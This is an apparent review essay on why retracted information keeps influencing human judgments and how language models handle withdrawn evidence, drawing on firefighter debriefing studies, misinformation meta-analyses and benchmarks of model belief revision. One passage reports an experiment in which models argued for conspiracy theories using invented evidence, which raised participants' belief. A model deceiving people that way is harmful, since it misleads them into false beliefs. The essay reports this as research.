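Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested beliefs about how the world works rather than about a person. Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had answered a test of risk preference. For some students, the successful firefighter had made the risky choices, and for others he had made the cautious ones. All of these students wrote a page explaining the relationship they had found.

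The researchers then told two-thirds of the students that the evidence was fictitious and randomly assigned, that other students had received the opposite evidence, and that the researchers themselves did not know the true relationship. Finally, the students gave their own views on whether risk-taking is related to success.

Among students who received no debriefing, those who had read the evidence for risk-taking expected successful firefighters to make the risky choice 52 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones, while those who had read the evidence for caution expected them to make it 14 points less often. Among debriefed students, the figures were 36 points more often and 1 point less often. The gap between the two evidence groups was therefore 66 points without debriefing and 37 with it, so residual influence (R) was 0.57. Both evidence groups received the same debriefing,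 so if its wording shifted everyone's answers by the same amount, that shift does not affect the gap.

Anderson and colleagues suspected that writing an explanation had helped the belief survive. In a second experiment, with 60 students, they asked only some of the debriefed students to write one. The table gives R, calculated from the group averages, for each of the three measures.

| Measure | Experiment 1, with explanation | Experiment 2, with explanation | Experiment 2, without explanation |
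|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices expected of good and bad firefighters | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| The same for new test questions | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Predictions about new trainees | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

More of the belief survived when students had explained it. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group in the second experiment had only ten students. The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation without being debriefed, so if explaining a belief strengthens it from the start, the middle column overstates how much survived.

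Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theories in the first experiment survived "virtually intact", because the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant. The averages suggest a drop of 29% to 43%, which could easily fail to reach significance in an experiment of this size. In the second experiment, the drop was significant among students who wrote no explanation. Debriefing therefore seems to have partly worked, although the evidence it discredited was only two invented cases.

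The explanations may have mattered because they did not depend on the two fictitious cases. Students given evidence for risk-taking described a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Those given the opposite evidence described a careful firefighter who weighs the dangers and a reckless one who endangers everyone. Either story stays plausible after the student who wrote it learns that the cases were made up. In the first experiment, students who wrote a general account of this kind held on to their belief more than those who merely restated the cases. In the second experiment, the link was weaker and not statistically significant.

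In interviews afterwards, all of the students could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. They still thought that the relationship they had explained was the true one. One student, whose evidence had favored risk-taking, warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

A student could defend this position. False evidence may remind someone of real evidence or point to a real cause, and it would be reasonable to keep a belief that now rests on those. Anderson and colleagues accept this for any one student. But chance decided which evidence each student saw, and the two groups ended up with different beliefs about the same occupation, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth. The same test would work on an evaluator given fictitious notes. If it gives different verdicts on the same item after retracted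 praise and after retracted criticism, the retraction has failed, whatever reasons it gives for each verdict.

### The warehouse fire

In debriefing experiments, researchers usually withdraw everything the participant has learned about the subject, but in ordinary life a retraction more often withdraws one statement from a longer account. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied this kind of retraction in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire. An early message said that someone had carelessly stored volatile materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty.

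Readers remembered the correction but still used the discredited cause when they answered questions about the fire. Some attributed its intensity to the volatile materials, and some thought an insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence. This is called the continued influence effect. A researcher who asked only whether the closet held volatile materials would wrongly conclude that the retraction had worked.

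Readers made fewer such inferences when the correction also supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson. But when Johnson and Seifert asked readers in a 1999 study to think of other causes themselves, the retraction was no more effective.

In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang tested whether warning people about misinformation reduces its influence as much as giving them an alternative account. They had 125 students read 14 short messages about a minibus accident. The fourth message said the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. For four of the five groups, the eleventh said the passengers were not elderly. After a 15-minute break, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out of the bus.

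Retracting the claim that the passengers were elderly reduced references to it, but not significantly. A general warning before the story that news reports do not always check their facts did not reduce them further. A specific warning, which described the continued influence effect and gave two examples, reduced the references by 53% to 63% on the six questions that most often prompted them. Telling students that the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party reduced them by 42% to 67%. In another experiment, combining the specific warning with this alternative account worked better than either alone, but the retracted claim still had some influence.

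These percentages probably understate how well both methods worked. The comparison group read about elderly passengers without a retraction, and no group read a version that never mentioned them. Some readers might have guessed that the passengers were frail even without being misled, and no correction could be expected to remove those guesses. The students who received warnings wrote as much as those who received only the retraction, so the warnings did not work simply by making them write less.

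### How much influence remains on average

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining correlation had a magnitude of 0.05 (p = 0.045, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance). This corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 15 points, the corrected group would score about 1.5 points away from people who had never been misled.

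This is much less than the firefighter experiments would suggest. Those experiments had few participants and were designed to encourage students to explain their beliefs. The average also combines corrections of very different quality, so strong ones could make it harder to see that weak ones failed. It doesn't measure how much influence remains after a correction, which depends on the size of the original bias as well as the effect of the correction.

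Other averages are in dispute. Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined studies on scientific misinformation and concluded that attempts to correct it had not succeeded on average. L. H. Butler and colleagues responded that such corrections are effective. Chan and Albarracín (2025) explained in their reply that they had pooled several lines of research, including belief perseverance, debunking and continued influence. These may not belong in one average, because a belief about fictitious firefighters in an experiment is very different from a belief about a vaccine that a fact check tries to correct.

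Much of the early advice on corrections came from the fear that they would backfire and leave people more misinformed. In *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) warned that repeating a myth can strengthen it by making it more familiar, so they advised writers to avoid repeating it and to emphasize the facts. Later experiments have found little evidence of this familiarity effect, even with false claims that the audience had never heard, where it seemed most likely.

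A second proposed kind of backfire occurs when a correction threatens someone's political views. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010, but several later studies failed to find it, and psychologists now regard it as rare. Repetition may be a greater risk with some language models. In tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-7B went back to outdated values after they were mentioned again.

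### Why a retracted claim keeps its influence

On one account, people build a model of an event as they read about it, and a retraction leaves a gap in the model. If the closet was empty, the fire has no cause. Readers prefer a complete but wrong story to an incomplete one, so they keep blaming the volatile materials. This explains why suggesting arson helps, since it fills the gap. The 1999 result is harder to explain this way, because readers who had thought of other causes did not use them to fill the gap.

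Another explanation is that people store both the false claim and its retraction in memory, but a question about the fire may bring back only the claim. Christopher Wahlheim and colleagues found in 2020 that people believed misinformation less when they remembered the correction than when they had forgotten it. The readers of the warehouse story remembered the correction when asked about it, but they may not have thought of it when answering other questions. This explanation could also account for the benefit of a specific warning, which gives readers a reason to check for a retraction before answering.

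A language model cannot forget a retraction in its context in the ordinary sense, but it can give the retraction too little weight, much as small models did with current values in Guo and colleagues' tests.

Neither account covers people who remember a retraction, accept it and fill the gap, but have already drawn other conclusions from the false claim. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The researchers asked participants whether they believed the accusation and what they thought of the accused person's character and likely behavior. The second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, tried several forms of correction and added questions about how favorably participants viewed the accused.

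In both experiments, the correction reduced belief in the accusation more than belief in the conclusions drawn from it. Someone who reads that a businessman committed fraud may conclude that he is greedy. Learning that he did not commit this fraud doesn't settle whether he is greedy, so the reader has no obvious reason to reconsider. The students who wrote about firefighters had drawn a similar kind of conclusion when they turned two cases into a general theory.

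Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter* (2026), reports further experiments in which corrections, especially those that explained why a claim was false, lowered belief in the claim more than they improved negative attitudes. In work on COVID-19, negative claims still had some effect after correction, while people overcorrected for positive claims and ended up with a worse opinion than they had held before reading them.

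Other experiments on false claims about a person have had mixed results, so this is unlikely to happen every time. The explanation still applies easily to evaluators. A judge might read that an answer's author invented a source and conclude that the author is careless. Retracting the claim about the source does not directly correct that conclusion, so the judge may then read an ordinary ambiguity elsewhere in the answer as another mistake.

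### When partial belief is correct

Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that continued influence is often rational, whereas the accounts above all treat it as an error. A retraction is one more piece of testimony, and a reader should weigh it against the original claim because the person who gives it may be wrong or dishonest.

Suppose that before hearing any reports about a car accident, you think there is a 20% chance that the driver was drunk, which is odds of 1 to 4. A police officer then reports that the driver was drunk. The officer would report this in 80% of cases where it was true and 20% of cases where it was false. The report is therefore four times as likely if the driver was drunk, so it multiplies the odds by 4.

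Next, a police spokesperson withdraws the report. The driver is a local politician, and you suspect the police might withdraw even a true report under pressure. You estimate they would withdraw the report in 30% of cases where the driver was drunk and 60% where he was sober. The retraction is half as likely if he was drunk, so it halves the odds that he was drunk.

| | Odds that the driver was drunk | Probability |
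|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After the officer's report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After the retraction | 1 to 2 | 33% |

After the retraction, the correct probability that the driver was drunk is 33%, so 44% of the original shift remains even without bias. A return to 20% is correct only if the retraction is exactly four times as likely when the driver was sober as when he was drunk. If it is eight times as likely, the correct probability is 11%, which is below the starting 20%.

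The estimates for the retraction must also account for the first report. People seldom announce that a driver was sober unless somebody has said otherwise, and a speaker who knows about the earlier report may be responding to it. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) argue in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* that earlier studies overlooked this dependence. In their model, a contradiction should also make the reader trust the sources less.

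The argument does not apply to every case. Suppose it turns out that the officer never saw the driver and chose what to report by tossing a coin. The report would then have been equally likely whether the driver was drunk or sober, so the belief should return to exactly 20%. Anderson and colleagues' students were in this position. The people who had invented the evidence told the students it was invented, and the students believed them, so they had no competing testimony to weigh.

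Evidence that people reason this way is mixed. Desai and colleagues found that 101 participants, as a group, endorsed the assumptions that make continued influence rational and lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other. But very few individuals could carry out the full calculation.

In their earlier conference paper, Madsen and colleagues used participants' own estimates to calculate how strongly they should believe a claim after its retraction, and found that they should believe it more than they had before the story. Participants showed the usual continued influence when they rated statements about the story, but they overcorrected when they gave a probability that the claim was true. That probability was lower than their own assumptions justified, and even lower than before the story. An evaluator's score and its written critique could disagree in the same way, so a test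 that uses only one of them could miss the problem.

People sometimes return to their original level of belief after a correction. In Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, read about a politician running for re-election. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and another later denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points out of 100 after the accusation. After the denial, it was within 3 points of its original level, whether the politician belonged to the reader's party, belonged to the other party, or had no party named in the story.

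Sanna and colleagues found no evidence of continued influence, but the initial rise was so small that a third of the bias could have remained undetected. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Sanna and Lagnado in which people discounted a claim when the corrector seemed more reliable than the original source, but were still influenced by it when the corrector seemed less reliable.

A 2020 study by O'Rear and Radvansky found the continued influence effect only among people who did not believe the correction, although the effect is supposed to involve people who accept it. If that is generally true, part of what psychologists have described as a failure to update is reasonable doubt about the person making the correction. An operator testing an AI evaluator would then need to check whether it believed the retraction before concluding that it had failed to use it.

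### Reversing beliefs that an AI had just created

Recent experiments used a much more thorough correction than one sentence in a news story. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited American adults who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a language model that was told to argue either for or against it and allowed to invent evidence.

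Participants whose model had argued for the theory received a correction in two stages. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one by one. The table gives the average changes in belief, in points.

| | Study 1 (GPT-4o without safeguards) | Study 2 (standard GPT-4o) |
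|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction, compared with just before it | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| After the correction, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the model argued against the theory (separate group) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control people's behavior. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for this with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. Corrections also reversed the effect in a later study in which newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, promoted conspiracy theories.

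Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the false persuasion, which is right relative to participants' starting beliefs. But the corrective conversation also argued against the theory, so a fairer baseline is people who heard the same arguments without having been misled. The studies had no such group, but participants whose model argued against the theory from the outset are a rough substitute. Their final belief in the theory was 6.3 points lower than that of the misled and corrected participants in Study 1, and 9.7 points lower in Study 2. On that comparison, about 46% and 82% of the original bias remained.

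These two figures are only rough, because the conversations differed. The model arguing against the theory could invent evidence, while the correction focused on particular false claims. Still, the figures make it hard to treat a belief below the starting point as proof that the false claims had lost all influence. That may not matter for the participants, since 91% of the theories were false, so lower belief was usually more accurate.

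The correction also had advantages that most retractions lack. It came within minutes, addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and let people ask questions. The participants had begun the experiment unsure, so they had no long-held belief to defend.

### What makes a retraction work

Explaining what is true, or at least why the claim is false, helps more than a bare denial. Walter and Tukachinsky found that coherent corrections were more successful, which fits the experiments on arson and hockey players. A separate meta-analysis, Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell*, found that appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to a source's credibility. Such explanations go beyond retraction and are a form of refutation.

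Corrections also worked better in Walter and Tukachinsky's analysis when they came from the source of the misinformation. If a source admits that it had no grounds for its claim, readers no longer have to choose between two sources, even though people trust a source less after it contradicts itself. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source.

Corrections also worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times or when the correction was delayed. The evidence on delay is not entirely consistent, since false claims can continue to influence people even when corrected immediately. Repeating the retraction is also commonly recommended, including by Lewandowsky and colleagues, but at least one early experiment found that repetition did not help.

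Correcting a claim after people have read it usually works better than warning them beforehand. Walter and Murphy found this across studies, and van Huijstee's dissertation reports the same for political misinformation. The specific warning about the minibus story is an exception, because it explained exactly how retracted information continues to affect reasoning. A process debriefing gives the same explanation afterwards.

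A correction should also address what people have concluded from the claim. This is a reasonable inference but not yet an established method, because Van Huijstee's experiments measured such conclusions but did not test a correction written to undo them. For the accused businessman, the correction would say that nothing else in the article gives any reason to think him dishonest.

A correction that works at first may not last. In *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), British participants read a fact check of a campaign claim from either the left-wing *Guardian* or the right-wing *Daily Telegraph*. The fact check corrected their beliefs about equally well from either newspaper, but the effect had gone by the follow-up survey. Costello and colleagues measured belief only minutes after their correction, so they could not have detected whether its effect faded later.

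## How language models revise a judgment when evidence is withdrawn

People who accept a retraction often keep relying on some of the retracted information. Language models can make the same mistake, but in a recent test of ten models, they more often made the opposite one: after one piece of evidence was withdrawn, they abandoned answers that the remaining evidence still supported.

Suppose an employer must hire the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and B has priority, so the employer picks B. If the statement that B has priority is then withdrawn, a model should disregard it, keep the rule and the scores, and work out the answer again. B still gets the job, but now because of the score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, A would get the job after the retraction.

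The retraction is worded identically whether A or B has the top score, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the answer should change. A reader who changes the answer after every retraction will wrongly reject B when B has the top score, and one who never changes it will wrongly keep B when A does.

### Withdrawing a claim and denying it

Withdrawing the claim that Milo is a cat is different from saying that he is not a cat. If every cat is an animal, the original claim proves that Milo is an animal. Once someone withdraws it, we no longer know whether he is an animal, but he still could be, since he may be a dog. Similarly, if someone withdraws a note saying that line 12 rejects negative values, a code reviewer has to read the line to find out what it does. A statement that line 12 lets negative values through would instead be evidence of a flaw.

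Logicians distinguish between retracting a claim and stating that its opposite is true. The best-known theory of belief change, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, has three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it (Almeida and Casals, 2026, *From Doyle to AGM*). A bare retraction calls for contraction, and a statement that the opposite is true calls for revision.

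Revising beliefs can involve a difficult choice about which one to drop. Almeida and Casals give the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. If this person learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil, they must drop at least one of the three beliefs, and logic does not determine which. A retraction avoids this problem because it specifies which item to drop.

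According to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), the core idea behind the AGM rules is minimal change, which means altering a set of beliefs as little as possible. This is why the employer should keep using the scores. But minimal change can also preserve beliefs that have lost their support. Someone who concluded that Milo is an animal because they thought he was a cat can stop believing he is a cat without contradicting that conclusion, so minimal change alone gives no reason to drop the conclusion. The students' theories about firefighters likewise survived without support after the students learned that the cases were invented.

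The computer scientist Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with a truth maintenance system, a program that records the justifications for each of its conclusions. Suppose someone enters the statements that Anne is blue, Anne is kind, blue people are quiet and kind people are quiet. The program then has two justifications for concluding that Anne is quiet. If someone withdraws the statement that she is blue, the program keeps the conclusion because the statement that she is kind still supports it. If that statement is withdrawn too, the program drops the conclusion, but it does not conclude that she is noisy.

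A language model has no built-in record of which evidence supports which conclusions, so when evidence is withdrawn, it has to work out which conclusions still hold while it generates the next answer.

### Ten models and a withdrawn premise

Park, Lim and Choi tested how well models do this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, using ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. Each model answered a question, read an instruction to withdraw part of the evidence, and answered the same question again. The original evidence and the model's first answer stayed in the context. There were four tasks:

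- In SimplePriority, the model chose among three candidates by the employer's rule above.
- In bAbI, it read reports of people's movements and said where someone was. If Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the kitchen report leaves her in the garden, while withdrawing the garden report puts her back in the kitchen.
- In FOLIO, it decided whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given a few premises, as in the example of Milo.
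- In ProofWriter, it did the same with facts and rules like those about Anne, and each withdrawal removed three of them at once.

Every task had cases where the right answer stayed the same and cases where it changed. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | First answer | After withdrawal, answer should stay | After withdrawal, answer should change |
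|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

SimplePriority gives the clearest result because nearly every first answer was right. The models could apply the rule and read the scores, but after the withdrawal they rejected the best candidate more than half the time.

The figures for FOLIO and ProofWriter are harder to interpret because Park and colleagues counted every case, including those where the model's first answer was already wrong. Low accuracy after a withdrawal therefore partly reflects the model's weak logical reasoning. The drop on FOLIO from 63.1% to 30.9% still shows that the withdrawal did harm. However, the 500 FOLIO test cases are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers produced them from only 24 original problems by renaming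 things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

Larger models did better on the simple task, but not consistently. When the correct answer should stay the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8% of the time, Qwen3-14B 17.1%, Qwen3-4B 29.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%. Size helped much less on FOLIO. Qwen3-32B fell from 82.2% on the first question to 40.8% when the answer should stay the same, and Gemma-3-27B fell from 76.6% to 26.4%.

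### Removing the candidate along with the priority

On SimplePriority, OLMo-3-7B chose correctly in 98.9% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 0.2% of those where it should stay the same. If it had picked one of the other two candidates at random, it would have been right in about half of the cases that called for a change. It therefore seems to have compared the scores correctly, but only after excluding the original candidate.

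Some of the models' written explanations show the same mistake. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both chose X on the grounds that its score of 774 was the highest. Their explanations included the correct rule but left S out of the comparison.

On FOLIO, a model can make the equivalent mistake by answering "Unknown" after any withdrawal. It would then score 100% on cases where the answer should change and 0% on cases where it should stay the same. Gemma-3-12B came close, scoring 97.0% on the first group and 12.2% on the second. High accuracy on cases that call for a change therefore does not show that a model has reconsidered the evidence.

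One possible explanation, though not a complete one, is that the models took the withdrawal as a hint. People rarely withdraw something that makes no difference, so a request to withdraw B's priority may suggest that B is the wrong choice. But when the researchers told five of the models to keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it, or to change it only if that evidence warranted a change, accuracy on such cases in SimplePriority rose by only 8.6 percentage points.

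Some models also treated a statement as false when it had only lost its support. In one ProofWriter example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could no longer be derived, but it answered "False" when it should have answered "Unknown". Park and colleagues chose these examples from cases that many models got wrong, so they do not show how common each error is.

### Keeping an answer that has lost its support

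bAbI was the only dataset on which the models did worse, on average, when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. Qwen3-14B located the person correctly 88.8% of the time when the answer should stay the same, but only 56.2% when it should change. The accuracy figures do not show what the wrong answers were. If a report that Mary is in the garden is withdrawn, a model that still places her there has kept using the report, while one that answers "Unknown" has overcorrected by also discarding the earlier information that she was in the kitchen. Both errors may contribute to the 56.4% average.

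*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) measured the first of these errors. Models answered a logic question, then answered it again with slightly edited premises. When their first answer was correct but the edit called for a different one, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B each kept the old answer 60% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B updated correctly whenever a new premise supported the conclusion, but it failed every time an edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. These models may be better at responding to a new reason than to the loss of an old one.

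This study tested each model on only 20 or 30 cases, without written reasoning, so the percentages are rough. They agree with one of Park and colleagues' results, in which Qwen3-4B answered only 15.4% of ProofWriter cases correctly when the answer should change. On FOLIO, the same model answered 91.0% of such cases correctly. Whether a model keeps an answer too long or gives it up too easily depends on the task as well as the model.

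A change in the prompt can also reduce one error while increasing the other. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-4B was right on SimplePriority in 61.7% of cases where the answer should stay the same and 55.8% of cases where it should change. When it gave a short reason before answering, its accuracy rose to 97.5% on the first kind of case but fell to 43.2% on the second. A test with only the first kind would have made the new prompt look like a nearly complete fix.

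### Reasoning, instructions and training

Park and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows how much each one changed average accuracy, in percentage points, in cases where the answer should stay the same. The figures for short reasoning cover all ten models, and the other figures cover five.

| Remedy | SimplePriority | bAbI | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning before the answer | +27.8 | +15.3 | +22.6 | +12.6 |
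| Instruction to judge from the remaining evidence | +8.6 | +3.0 | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Instruction to answer carefully | +7.0 | +0.9 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the same task | +44.5 | +31.5 | +36.1 | +53.2 |
| Fine-tuning on SimplePriority only | | +5.8 | +6.0 | +2.0 |

Short reasoning raised average accuracy on SimplePriority from 46.7% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from a few models. Qwen3-14B improved from 17.1% to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B only from 5.4% to 9.0%. Reasoning also brought large gains on bAbI and ProofWriter when the answer should change, but made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

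These gains overstate how much reasoning improves revision itself, because the models reasoned only before their second answer. On bAbI, they were more accurate after the withdrawal than before it, which suggests that reasoning helped them follow the story in general. Their reasoning was also brief, and this experiment does not show how well models would do if they wrote thousands of words of reasoning before answering, as many current models can.

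Instructions helped far less. Across the four tasks, telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same and 1.9 points when it should change. The specific advice may not explain even this small gain, since a general request to be careful produced most of it on SimplePriority. Telling the models to check whether their previous answer was still correct raised accuracy by 0.8 points when the answer should stay the same and lowered it by 1.7 points when it should change.

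Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, worked best. The researchers trained five models on 500 examples of each task, or 1,000 for SimplePriority, using only the correct final answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on SimplePriority rose from 17.1% to 99.8% in cases where the answer should stay the same. FOLIO remained difficult, and no model got more than 72% of those cases right after training.

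The models may have learned patterns specific to each task rather than how to retract evidence in general. When the answer should stay the same, training on SimplePriority raised accuracy on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 16.4% to 5.6%. When the answer should change, average accuracy on FOLIO fell by 3.6 points. Training one model on all four tasks in turn raised accuracy on all of them, although accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes slipped unless the researchers mixed in old examples. An operator who fine-tunes an evaluator on retractions in one kind of work should therefore test it again on every other kind.

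### Blocking access to the evidence

An earlier answer in the context could lead a model to repeat it, or the withdrawn evidence could still influence the model's judgment. To find out which mattered, Park and colleagues took nine of the models and blocked attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer, to the original evidence, the first answer or both.

On SimplePriority, when the answer should stay the same, blocking access to the first answer changed average accuracy by only 0.9 points. Blocking access to the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points, as expected if the models needed to look up the scores. The effect of blocking the first answer differed between models, with Qwen3-4B becoming 22.2 points more accurate and Gemma-3-4B 17.9 points less accurate.

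On FOLIO, blocking both sources lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points on problems where the answer should stay the same. These problems can't be solved without the premises, so either the models received the information by another route or they were largely giving a habitual answer, such as "Unknown". The words after the evidence could already have carried information from it, as in Ding's experiments. After generating the first word of its answer, the model could also still draw on everything, including the blocked sources.

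The runs with and without blocking are also hard to compare because they used different software and separately generated first answers. The researchers later repeated the experiment on matched conversations, blocking several positions at a time, and again found mostly small effects except on bAbI. They conclude that these results do not show whether the models reassess the remaining evidence.

The models' own reports were also inconclusive. Before any withdrawal, they reported needing to revisit the original evidence in no more than 4% of cases on average. They reported this need more often after a withdrawal, but on three of the four tasks they did so less often when their answer should have stayed the same than when it should have changed. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, they also made more errors in the cases where they reported this need less often.

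### Taking back their own mistakes

In the cases so far, a user has told the model what to withdraw, but an evaluator may also need to take back a verdict without being told that it is wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when models take back wrong answers they have just given. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They collected such answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B and let each model continue writing after its mistake.

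The models rarely took back their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B took back 25.8% of its wrong answers to questions like the one about politicians, and the other two took back 11.2% and 13.2%. On questions that asked for the child of a given parent, all three took back a smaller share, and OLMo-2-7B took back only 1.5%. Between 77% and 99% of the answers the models took back were wrong.

To find out why, Yang and Jia used other questions to train a probe that detects, from a model's internal state, whether the model treats an answer as correct. The probe was poor at identifying which of the model's own answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the model would take back. The model apparently treated a mistake as true while generating the answer, even though it had the knowledge to reject it.

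The researchers then pushed the models' internal states toward treating an answer as wrong, and the models took back more than 70% of all their answers, both right and wrong. In one version of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B took back 97.2% of its wrong answers, but only about half of the answers it took back were wrong. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, so the share would have been about the same if it had taken back every answer. The push changed the models' threshold for taking back an answer without improving their discrimination between right and wrong answers.

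Fine-tuning on examples of right and wrong answers made Llama-3.1-8B better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. It retracted 84.5% of its wrong answers about politicians and similar subjects, and 78% of the answers it retracted were wrong. The model's internal signal also matched the truth more closely after fine-tuning.

A much simpler change, adding the word "is" after the model's answer, also helped in some cases. Llama-3.1-8B often stopped right after giving a name, which left it no chance to take the answer back. When the added word made it continue, the share of wrong answers it took back rose from 25.8% to 57.4%, though there was no improvement on the questions about parents. An evaluator that gives only a one-word verdict may similarly miss mistakes that it would catch if it had to continue. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, noting that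 these often take back answers as they work.

Models correct themselves more readily when given a second chance. University of Arizona researchers tested seven chatbots in long conversations that included false statements, according to Kelley's *Study*, a university press release. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. The release gives no correction rates for GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B.

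A perfect record on errors does not show that a model would keep a correct answer if someone questioned it. DeepSeek-R1 was also the most easily persuaded of the seven models, although the researchers attribute this mostly to sarcastic replies that they could not interpret reliably. Within one conversation, some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. All seven models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

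### Events that make old information out of date

A later event can make evidence useless even if nobody withdraws it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when this happens. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, breaking a leg. An assistant planning the user's commute after that should not suggest a bicycle. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

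The benchmark covers larger and newer models than the studies above. Each model answered three kinds of prompt about each scenario: a direct question, a question that assumed the old information was still true, and a practical request that mentioned neither the old information nor the event. The table shows average accuracy over the whole benchmark and accuracy on the easier half of the scenarios, in which both statements concern the same fact, such as where the user lives.

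| Model | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified the old information as out of date, but it often accepted a question's premise that the information was still current. An evaluator could likewise acknowledge that a note is invalid when asked about it, then rely on the note when a developer asks how serious the described flaw is. Readers of the warehouse story similarly remembered that the closet was empty but still blamed its contents for the fire.

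In the harder scenarios, the event undermined the old information only indirectly, as the broken leg undermines the earlier information about cycling. Gemini's accuracy fell to 69.0% on direct questions and 14.0% on questions with a false assumption. These scores cannot be compared with those for explicit retractions, because a model in this test first had to detect the conflict in a very long history. GPT-5 and Gemini made no mistakes in Guo and colleagues' tests, where users stated their new preferences outright.

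Chao and colleagues also examined memory systems, which store facts from past conversations and look them up later. These systems often failed even when they found the new information. When new information arrived, LightMem found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories for an update. The researchers built an alternative, CUPMem, that decides whether old memories still hold as soon as new information arrives, much as a truth maintenance system would. CUPMem raised the small model GPT-4o-mini's score on the whole benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. The model still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the practical requests, so labeling a memory as outdated did not ensure that the model would plan accordingly.

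In every scenario, the right response is to stop relying on something. A system that discards old memories too readily could therefore score well, and CUPMem's 68.0% does not rule this out. *PACMI* (2026) describes a benchmark that can detect this error. Each of its 100 cases contains a chain of memories that depend on one another and a related memory that remains valid after the new evidence.

### Withdrawn accusations and withdrawn assurances

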